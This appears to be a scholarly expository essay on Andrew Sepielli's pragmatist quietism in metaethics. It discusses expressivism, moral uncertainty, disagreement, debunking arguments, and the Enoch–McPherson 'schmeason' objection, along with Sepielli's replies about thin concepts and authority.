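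A belief can be ordinary even when there is nothing for it to get right about the world. James's companions had beliefs about the squirrel, and no one needs to invent a special attitude to describe them. A belief formed in superficial inquiry can also shape what someone later expects to happen. If a convinced utilitarian hears from a friend she trusts that a new policy is right, she will expect it to make people better off.

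### Beliefs or attitudes

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard are the best-known defenders of a sophisticated expressivism that tries to keep ordinary talk of moral truth. Like them, Sepielli wants ethics to be independent of metaphysics and denies that fundamental ethical judgments represent the world in a way that raises questions about strange properties. Expressivists explain this by the kind of mental state an ethical judgment is, such as a plan or a favourable attitude, while Sepielli explains it by the kind of inquiry that produces the judgment.

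Sepielli gave Marshall several reasons to prefer his explanation. First, it isn't clear why a practical state of mind could not also represent the world. On Sepielli's account, whether a state of mind is practical is irrelevant to whether it offers accurate representation. The squirrel dispute doesn't offer accurate representation either, even though it moves no one to act.

Second, the expressivist account covers ethical judgments but apparently not claims about ethics, such as the claim that moral properties exist. If those claims represent the world, expressivists have to say whether moral properties exist, and Sepielli thinks either answer causes them trouble. His own account covers both, because he thinks neither kind of dispute offers truthy value.

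Third, Sepielli avoids several objections to views that deny that ethical judgments are beliefs. He mentions the Frege–Geach problem and Cian Dorr's objection about wishful thinking. To see Dorr's objection, suppose a man believes that if lying is wrong, liars will suffer in an afterlife. He then accepts that lying is wrong, and infers that liars will suffer. If his moral judgment is a desire-like attitude, he seems to have reached a conclusion about the afterlife partly by changing what he wants.

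Sepielli also complains that expressivists give one explanation of what makes ethical claims worth accepting and a different one for other claims, whereas pragmatism appeals to value in both cases. But he concedes that an expressivist could consistently be a pragmatist. The complaint therefore applies only to expressivists who reject pragmatism, and it does not show that ethical judgments are beliefs.

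Expressivists still have an advantage in explaining why moral judgments move people to act, since we would expect this if a moral judgment is a plan. Sepielli takes this influence on action as a starting point, though most ordinary beliefs lack it.

### Confidence in a moral theory

Sepielli's book has no section title about decisions under normative uncertainty, so any account of how the book fits his earlier work on that subject has to be a reconstruction. One can start from his definition of ethical truth, on which a moral belief is true so long as an otherwise ideal advisor who held it would advise all and only right actions. Being 20% confident in utilitarianism would then mean being 20% confident that a perfectly informed utilitarian advisor would always advise people rightly.

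This fits the earlier work well in one respect. Doubt about a moral theory becomes doubt about which acts are right, not about whether moral properties exist. Sepielli had already been assigning probabilities on moral grounds, as with the father who would not teach his daughter to drive. In the 2018 chapter, he considers the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be worse to intend a harm than merely to foresee it. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more probable that someone ought to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, but not certain, because there may be another reason not to push him.

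The phrase "all and only" is a problem because one piece of bad advice makes a theory false. Someone who thinks utilitarianism is right about nearly everything should therefore have almost no confidence in it. She would do better to divide her confidence among narrower claims, such as that factory farming is as bad as cruelty to people, but the definition works worst for single claims.

The definition also leaves out how much better or worse acts are, which the calculation in Sepielli's early work requires. It mentions only whether they are right. Sepielli could extend the definition to advice about risk. Two advisors may rank three outcomes in the same order and still disagree about whether to give up the middle one for an even chance of the best or the worst. A belief about the size of a gap in value would then be true if it led an advisor to recommend the right gambles. This would determine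 the size of the gaps within each theory but would not put two theories on a common scale, because each advisor holds only one theory.

If, as pragmatists think, people should hold moral beliefs because of the good those beliefs do, then the best attitude to a true moral theory would seem to be complete confidence, since doubt could only lead them away from right acts. This doesn't help someone who doesn't know which theory is true, and it invites the complaint that Sepielli made against Elizabeth Harman. A pragmatist in doubt has to consider how likely a belief is to do good. She needs this epistemic probability to apply the standard of value, and she can't get it from that standard alone.

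### Disagreement

Other people's opinions are a common source of doubt. Disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone as likely as oneself to be right about a question, seems to be a reason to lose some confidence. But Fritz and McPherson observe in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics* that in many moral cases it is natural to expect a rational person to hold firm.

Sepielli thinks people should decide who is a moral peer, superior or inferior on ethical grounds alone. He rejects tests for a special faculty or for skill in analysing moral concepts, which a philosopher might use if she thought moral knowledge came from one of these. A brilliant analyst of the concept of cruelty may still be a poor judge of what is cruel, and someone who sees nothing wrong with kicking dogs has given others a reason to discount her opinion about pigs. Sepielli admits that his approach will sometimes beg the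 question, but says that every other way of sorting people does too.

Sepielli's approach still allows disagreement to lower some people's confidence in their moral views. Two friends who agree about nearly every moral question but disagree about eating meat have good ethical grounds for treating each other as peers, and so for becoming less sure. People who disagree about nearly everything will seldom have such grounds, so their disagreement will do little to lower their confidence. Weather forecasters can settle who is more reliable by checking past forecasts against the weather, but ethics has no such record to check if Sepielli is right that fundamental ethical beliefs have no predictive value.

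### Debunking arguments

Debunking arguments cite the origins of moral beliefs as a reason to distrust them. As Sepielli states the argument, our ethical views were shaped by biological evolution, social struggles and other processes. Evolution tended to favour views that helped people survive and reproduce, and the truth of those views does not help explain why people came to hold them. If ethical truth is also independent of our attitudes, it is hard to see why our views should match it. We must then either give up objectivism or accept that our ethical beliefs are unjustified.

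Sepielli agrees that ethical truth as such does not explain our ethical beliefs. He also accepts that ordinary knowledge requires a causal connection to the world. Whether there are socks in a drawer, for example, depends on how its contents are arranged, and no one can know about that arrangement without some causal connection to it. But he thinks this requirement comes from the kind of truth involved. On his view, the truth that harming the innocent is wrong does not require any further arrangement of the world or any special property, so there is nothing to which our ethical beliefs would need a causal connection.

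Realists who think ethical truth consists in the presence of non-natural properties cannot give this reply, since on their view there is something for ethical beliefs to be connected to. In *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, Williamson (2022) defends moral realism without giving ethical truth a special nature. He argues that none of the main current theories of knowledge requires a causal connection. If he is right, the causal version of the debunking argument fails even against those realists.

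Sepielli acknowledges that his reply has a drawback. He cannot use ethical truth to explain why our moral faculties are reliable, so to that extent their reliability remains a brute fact, with no further explanation. He thinks everyone has to accept some brute facts. He also regards the wish to reduce their number as part of ethics, to be balanced against other aims, such as giving the right verdicts about particular cases.

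A debunker will object that an unexplained match between our beliefs and the truth is more than untidy, because people whose history had taught them to admire cruelty would be equally sure of their own reliability. Sepielli can answer that they would be wrong, since cruelty hurts its victims, and that no one needs a theory of moral faculties to see this. This answer gives a reason to reject their view but doesn't explain how we came to have the better history, which on his account may simply have been luck.

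A quietist can still treat the origins of some moral beliefs as a reason to doubt them. If a man discovers that his family began to believe another people were inferior when it started to profit from their labour, he has a good reason to distrust the belief. But that reason depends on the moral judgment that people are prone to excuse the wrongs they profit from. The debunker wanted an argument that doesn't depend on any such judgment, and Sepielli holds that there isn't one.

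## Rival concepts of a reason and the critics' verdicts

David Enoch and Tristram McPherson argue that ethics might not be objective even if some reasons for action don't depend on anyone's approval. Another community could guide itself by something other than reasons, and a quietist might be unable to show that this was a mistake.

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch imagines people who use the concept of a "counter-reason". When they judge that there is a counter-reason to do something, they tend to do it, and they criticise those who don't. Counter-reasons play the part in their lives that reasons play in ours. But these people find it obvious that someone has a counter-reason to do what will cause them pain. In McPherson's version, someone has "schmeason" to do something just to the extent that it will increase the net suffering in the world.

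Unlike most objections to quietism, this one grants that quietists can account for reasons. But if no one can question all talk of reasons from outside, the same is true of talk of schmeasons, the rival concept. People who follow reasons and people who follow schmeasons can each condemn the other group by their own standard. Someone who wonders which standard to follow learns little from hearing that she has most reason to follow reasons.

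Sepielli told Marshall that only one argument against quietism is stronger. According to that argument, no general picture of the world makes sense of quietism, so the view amounts to special pleading for ethics.

In *Quietism and Counter-Normativity* (2021), Sepielli agrees that ethics would not be objective if schmeasons existed, could conflict with reasons, and had just as much authority. Enoch denies that schmeasons exist. McPherson thinks reasons have more authority, because the concept of a reason picks out a "robustly normative" property and the concept of a schmeason does not. Sepielli thinks quietists can deny either the conflict or the equal authority, depending on how thin the two concepts are. The last chapter of Sepielli (2022) works through the same possibilities.

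### Thin concepts

A thin concept is an evaluative concept, such as "ought", that people can use without accepting any particular non-evaluative test for it. "Wittiest" is not thin, because if someone called Hamid's remark the wittiest of the evening for being so nurturing and empathetic, we would think the speaker didn't understand the word. But someone who thinks we ought to cause pain may understand "ought" perfectly well and have a terrible moral view. A completely thin concept has no built-in connections to non-evaluative beliefs, though it can be connected to motives, emotions and other evaluative concepts.

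Sepielli defines a concept by the inferences people must actually make to count as using it, whereas philosophers usually define it by the inferences it makes valid. He prefers his psychological definition because the usual one can lead people to draw ethical conclusions from facts about meaning. On his definition, someone who ignores the test built into "wittiest" is no longer thinking about wit, so she isn't making a mistake about it.

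### If both concepts are completely thin

"Schmeason" can rival "reason" only if it influences motivation in the same way. "Good" influences people differently, since it has more to do with approval and satisfaction than directly with action, and no one thinks this difference threatens objectivity. If "schmeason" is also completely thin, anyone who understands its psychological role understands the whole concept.

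Sepielli would therefore do ethics to find out what we have schmeason to do, just as he would with reasons. He would compare his intuitions about cases with his intuitions about principles, weigh competing claims, and ask whether he has enough empathy to judge well. He would conclude that we have schmeason not to harm innocent people. Reasons and schmeasons then favour the same acts, so the two standards cannot conflict.

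The other community disagrees, but Sepielli thinks it is wrong about schmeasons, just as people with a bad moral theory are wrong about reasons. Enoch's only support for saying that pain is a counter-reason is that the people who use the concept think so. Their usage would settle the matter only if usage fixed what a concept applies to and this fact about meaning could decide an ethical question, which a quietist denies. Sepielli suspects that critics attribute such a view to quietists because some quietists have encouraged that reading. Scanlon's talk of standards internal to a domain can sound like this view, and Rorty recommended what he called "ethnocentrism", which privileges a community's own norms.

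Matti Eklund has suggested another way to avoid the conflict. Perhaps a thin concept's role determines what it refers to, so that two concepts with the same role must refer to the same thing. Sepielli can't accept this because it would make ethics depend on a theory of reference, whereas he treats his claim that reasons and schmeasons coincide as an ethical one.

Sepielli still has to explain how knowing a concept's psychological role could help anyone apply it. Someone who knows that a bachelor is an unmarried man knows what to look for, but a completely thin concept comes with no such description. He answers that people can "work backwards". Suppose that anyone who believes she ought to do something will either feel motivated to do it or regret not doing it. She can ask what kind of reasoning would lead to a conclusion with that effect, and reason that way.

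For example, a woman deciding whether to report a friend's fraud may care about the victims, the law and the friend. If she considers only the law, her conclusion will move her in some situations but not all. She has to consider everything she cares about to reach a conclusion that settles what to do. Sepielli adds that this conclusion will motivate her even if she is bad at ethical reasoning, though she may well reach the truth if she is good at it.

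### If only "reason" is completely thin

McPherson seems to define schmeasons as favouring suffering. If so, no one can use the concept without counting suffering in an act's favour, so the concept is not completely thin. Reasons and schmeasons can then conflict. Sepielli replies that reasons have more authority, meaning that when the two seem to conflict, it is rational to do what one thinks one has reason to do.

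Sepielli's theory of authority starts from examples such as "the best basketball play". A player may see that a deliberate foul would be the best basketball play, wonder whether she ought to commit it, and hold back if she decides she ought not. But it would be strange for her to decide what she ought to do, all things considered, and then hesitate just because it isn't the best basketball play.

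Sepielli explains this by what each concept requires us to treat as relevant or irrelevant. Anyone who uses the concept of the best basketball play must treat winning basketball games as relevant, and arguably must treat everything unrelated to winning as irrelevant. The concept of "ought" has no such limits. Sepielli does think that some things are irrelevant to what we ought to do, but he thinks so for ethical reasons, not because the concept requires it. On his theory, a standard has more authority when its concept puts fewer limits on what can count as relevant.

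He gives three arguments for the theory:

- It ranks familiar standards correctly. "Just" comes out as more authoritative than "distributively just", for instance. It also explains the ranking, whereas defining authority as a connection to what we ought to do would not explain why "ought" itself has authority.
- It explains why following the narrower standard is irrational. A belief about the wittiest remark guides someone who takes for granted the aims of being clever and making people laugh. Once she asks whether she ought to say it, she has put those aims in question.
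- It explains why following the narrower standard is a kind of fetishism. The person is responding partly to limits built into a concept, when she should respond only to the world, including the people her act affects.

The charge of fetishism is the least convincing of these. A player who passes because she wants her team to win is responding to the game and need not be thinking about the concept of a best play.

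The argument about aims is better, but it applies more easily to wit than to schmeasons. Verdicts about wit stop motivating people who no longer care about being funny. The schmeasoners' concept is supposed to motivate them in every situation, as "reason" motivates us, so asking a more open question might not weaken its influence. Sepielli can reply that it would be irrational for them to keep following it, but the schmeasoners could dispute that claim about rationality as well.

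One might also ask whether a quietist can consistently accept this theory, since it draws an ethical conclusion from facts about concepts. Sepielli replies that quietism excludes only considerations that don't matter ethically, and that which considerations those are is itself an ethical question. A quietist should even treat it as an open question whether the number of atoms in the Hindenburg matters.

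Sepielli objects to a different kind of argument, such as "'good' refers to pleasure, so it is true that pleasure is good, so pleasure is good", which relies on rules about reference and truth that apply to every subject. His theory of authority relies on no such rules. It would make no sense, for example, to say that the standard of being an African elephant lacks authority because the concept "African elephant" is too thick.

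This lets a quietist use the theory, but only as an ethical theory that people can reject on ethical grounds. Some will want to reject it because Sepielli also uses it to argue for consequentialism. He thinks the question of what it would be good to have happen leaves even more open than the question of what one ought to do.

A critic could also grant that reasons are more authoritative but say that schmeasons are more "schmauthoritative". Sepielli replies, as before, that if "schmauthoritative" is as thin as "authoritative", the two terms apply to the same standards, and if it is thicker, authority takes precedence over schmauthority. He would say the same about any further invented concept, and he admits that nothing outside ethics makes these answers true.

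Sepielli argues that his opponents are no better off. McPherson would have to say that authority is more robustly normative than schmauthority, and so on up the series. Enoch denies that schmeasons exist, but good football plays plainly do, and he still needs to explain why reasons take precedence over them.

### If no ethical concept is completely thin

Sepielli concedes that quietism could not secure objectivity if "reason" and "schmeason" were equally thin but each had some non-evaluative test built in. The two standards could then conflict, and neither would have more authority. A thinner concept might settle the conflict, but Sepielli assumes for the sake of argument that no ethical concept is thinner than "reason".

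Sepielli finds this possibility implausible because it implies that no one could even invent a completely thin ethical concept. In his view, there is a concept for every conceivable combination of psychological roles, whether or not anyone has ever used it. He takes the idea from David Lewis's principle that parts of different possible worlds can be put together to make another possible world. Some of these concepts are defective, such as "married bachelor", which contains a contradiction, and "tonk", a connective invented by the logician Arthur Prior that would let people infer anything from anything. Sepielli sees no such defect in a completely thin "ought".

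Anscombe would say that its defect is that it has no sense and therefore no correct application. Sepielli's answer depends on his earlier claim that ethics doesn't have to wait for a theory of meaning. Without that claim, being able to invent a thin concept would not help him much, because defining a word by its effect on people is easier than showing that there is a right way to apply it.

McPherson's defence of objectivity also works only if some properties really are more robustly normative than others, and reasons are more so than schmeasons. If schmeasons were more robustly normative than reasons, the same defence would show that objective morality requires us to maximise suffering.

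### The published reviews

Kalf's *Review of Sepielli, A. (2022) Pragmatist quietism* appeared in the journal Ethics in October 2023. Analysis published a symposium on the book in 2024. In his précis, Sepielli names the commentators as Shamik Dasgupta, Sarah McGrath and Matthew Bedke. Bedke's paper is titled *Truth, Value and the Aim of Inquiry*. Sepielli's PhilPeople profile lists his "Replies to Bedke, McGrath and Dasgupta" in the same issue.

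### Working backwards in the other community

The schmeasoners can also use Sepielli's method of working backwards. A schmeasoner who learns our word "reason" could notice that it plays the same part in our lives that "schmeason" plays in hers, and ask what reasoning would lead to conclusions with that role. She would then take account of everything she cares about. Because she welcomes suffering, she would conclude that we have reason to cause it, and that we have been misapplying our own word.

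A member of either community can therefore consistently say both that reasons and schmeasons favour the same acts, whatever anyone thinks, and that the other community is wrong about which acts those are. Sepielli says this about the schmeasoners.

It isn't clear that Enoch's realism does any better. Even if he is right that reasons exist and schmeasons don't, a schmeasoner could accept this and still ask why she should start being guided by reasons, when the prospect of suffering has always been enough to move her.

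In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a similar point against another realist, Timothy Williamson. Williamson holds that normative claims often express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane replies that even if Williamson is right, knowing what we ought to do, understood as knowing a fact, does not settle what to do.

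### Whether the symmetry matters

The two communities reach and defend their moral beliefs in similar ways. Both can be consistent and careful, both act on their conclusions, and each can explain why the other is mistaken.

A partial parallel in science is a group of people who expect the future to be unlike the past. When told that their method has always failed, they answer that it is therefore due to succeed, which supports the method by its own standard. But they will keep eating whatever made them ill last time. The schmeasoners need not make such mistakes, since they can predict as well as we can how much an act will hurt. Sepielli can't say that experience will correct them, because he thinks fundamental ethical beliefs have no predictive value.

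The two communities reason in symmetrical ways, but one tries to relieve pain and the other tries to cause it, so the symmetry doesn't show that neither is right. Sepielli thinks this difference is the one that matters, and anyone can describe it in non-moral terms. A critic may object that the schmeasoners count the same difference in their own favour. But this defeats objectivity only if a consideration has to persuade both sides before it can make one of them right, and few objectivists would accept that condition.

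The symmetry is also compatible with objectivism as Sepielli defines it. If we had grown up as schmeasoners, torture would still have been wrong and we would have failed to see it.

The symmetry does remove one kind of reassurance, because someone who considers only how carefully the two communities reason cannot tell which of them has the truth. To say more, she has to appeal to the badness of pain, and a schmeasoner will reject that appeal. Sepielli accepts that objectivity requires a satisfactory account of how we respond to reasons better than the schmeasoners do. He can offer only an ethical account, and quietists and their opponents disagree about whether that is satisfactory.

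Sepielli's reply changes what the objection is about. Enoch and McPherson meant to raise a problem beyond ordinary moral disagreement, namely that two communities could each be right by a different standard. If both concepts are completely thin, there is only one standard, and the communities disagree about whether suffering counts for or against an act. That is an extreme moral disagreement, the kind every objectivist has to address.
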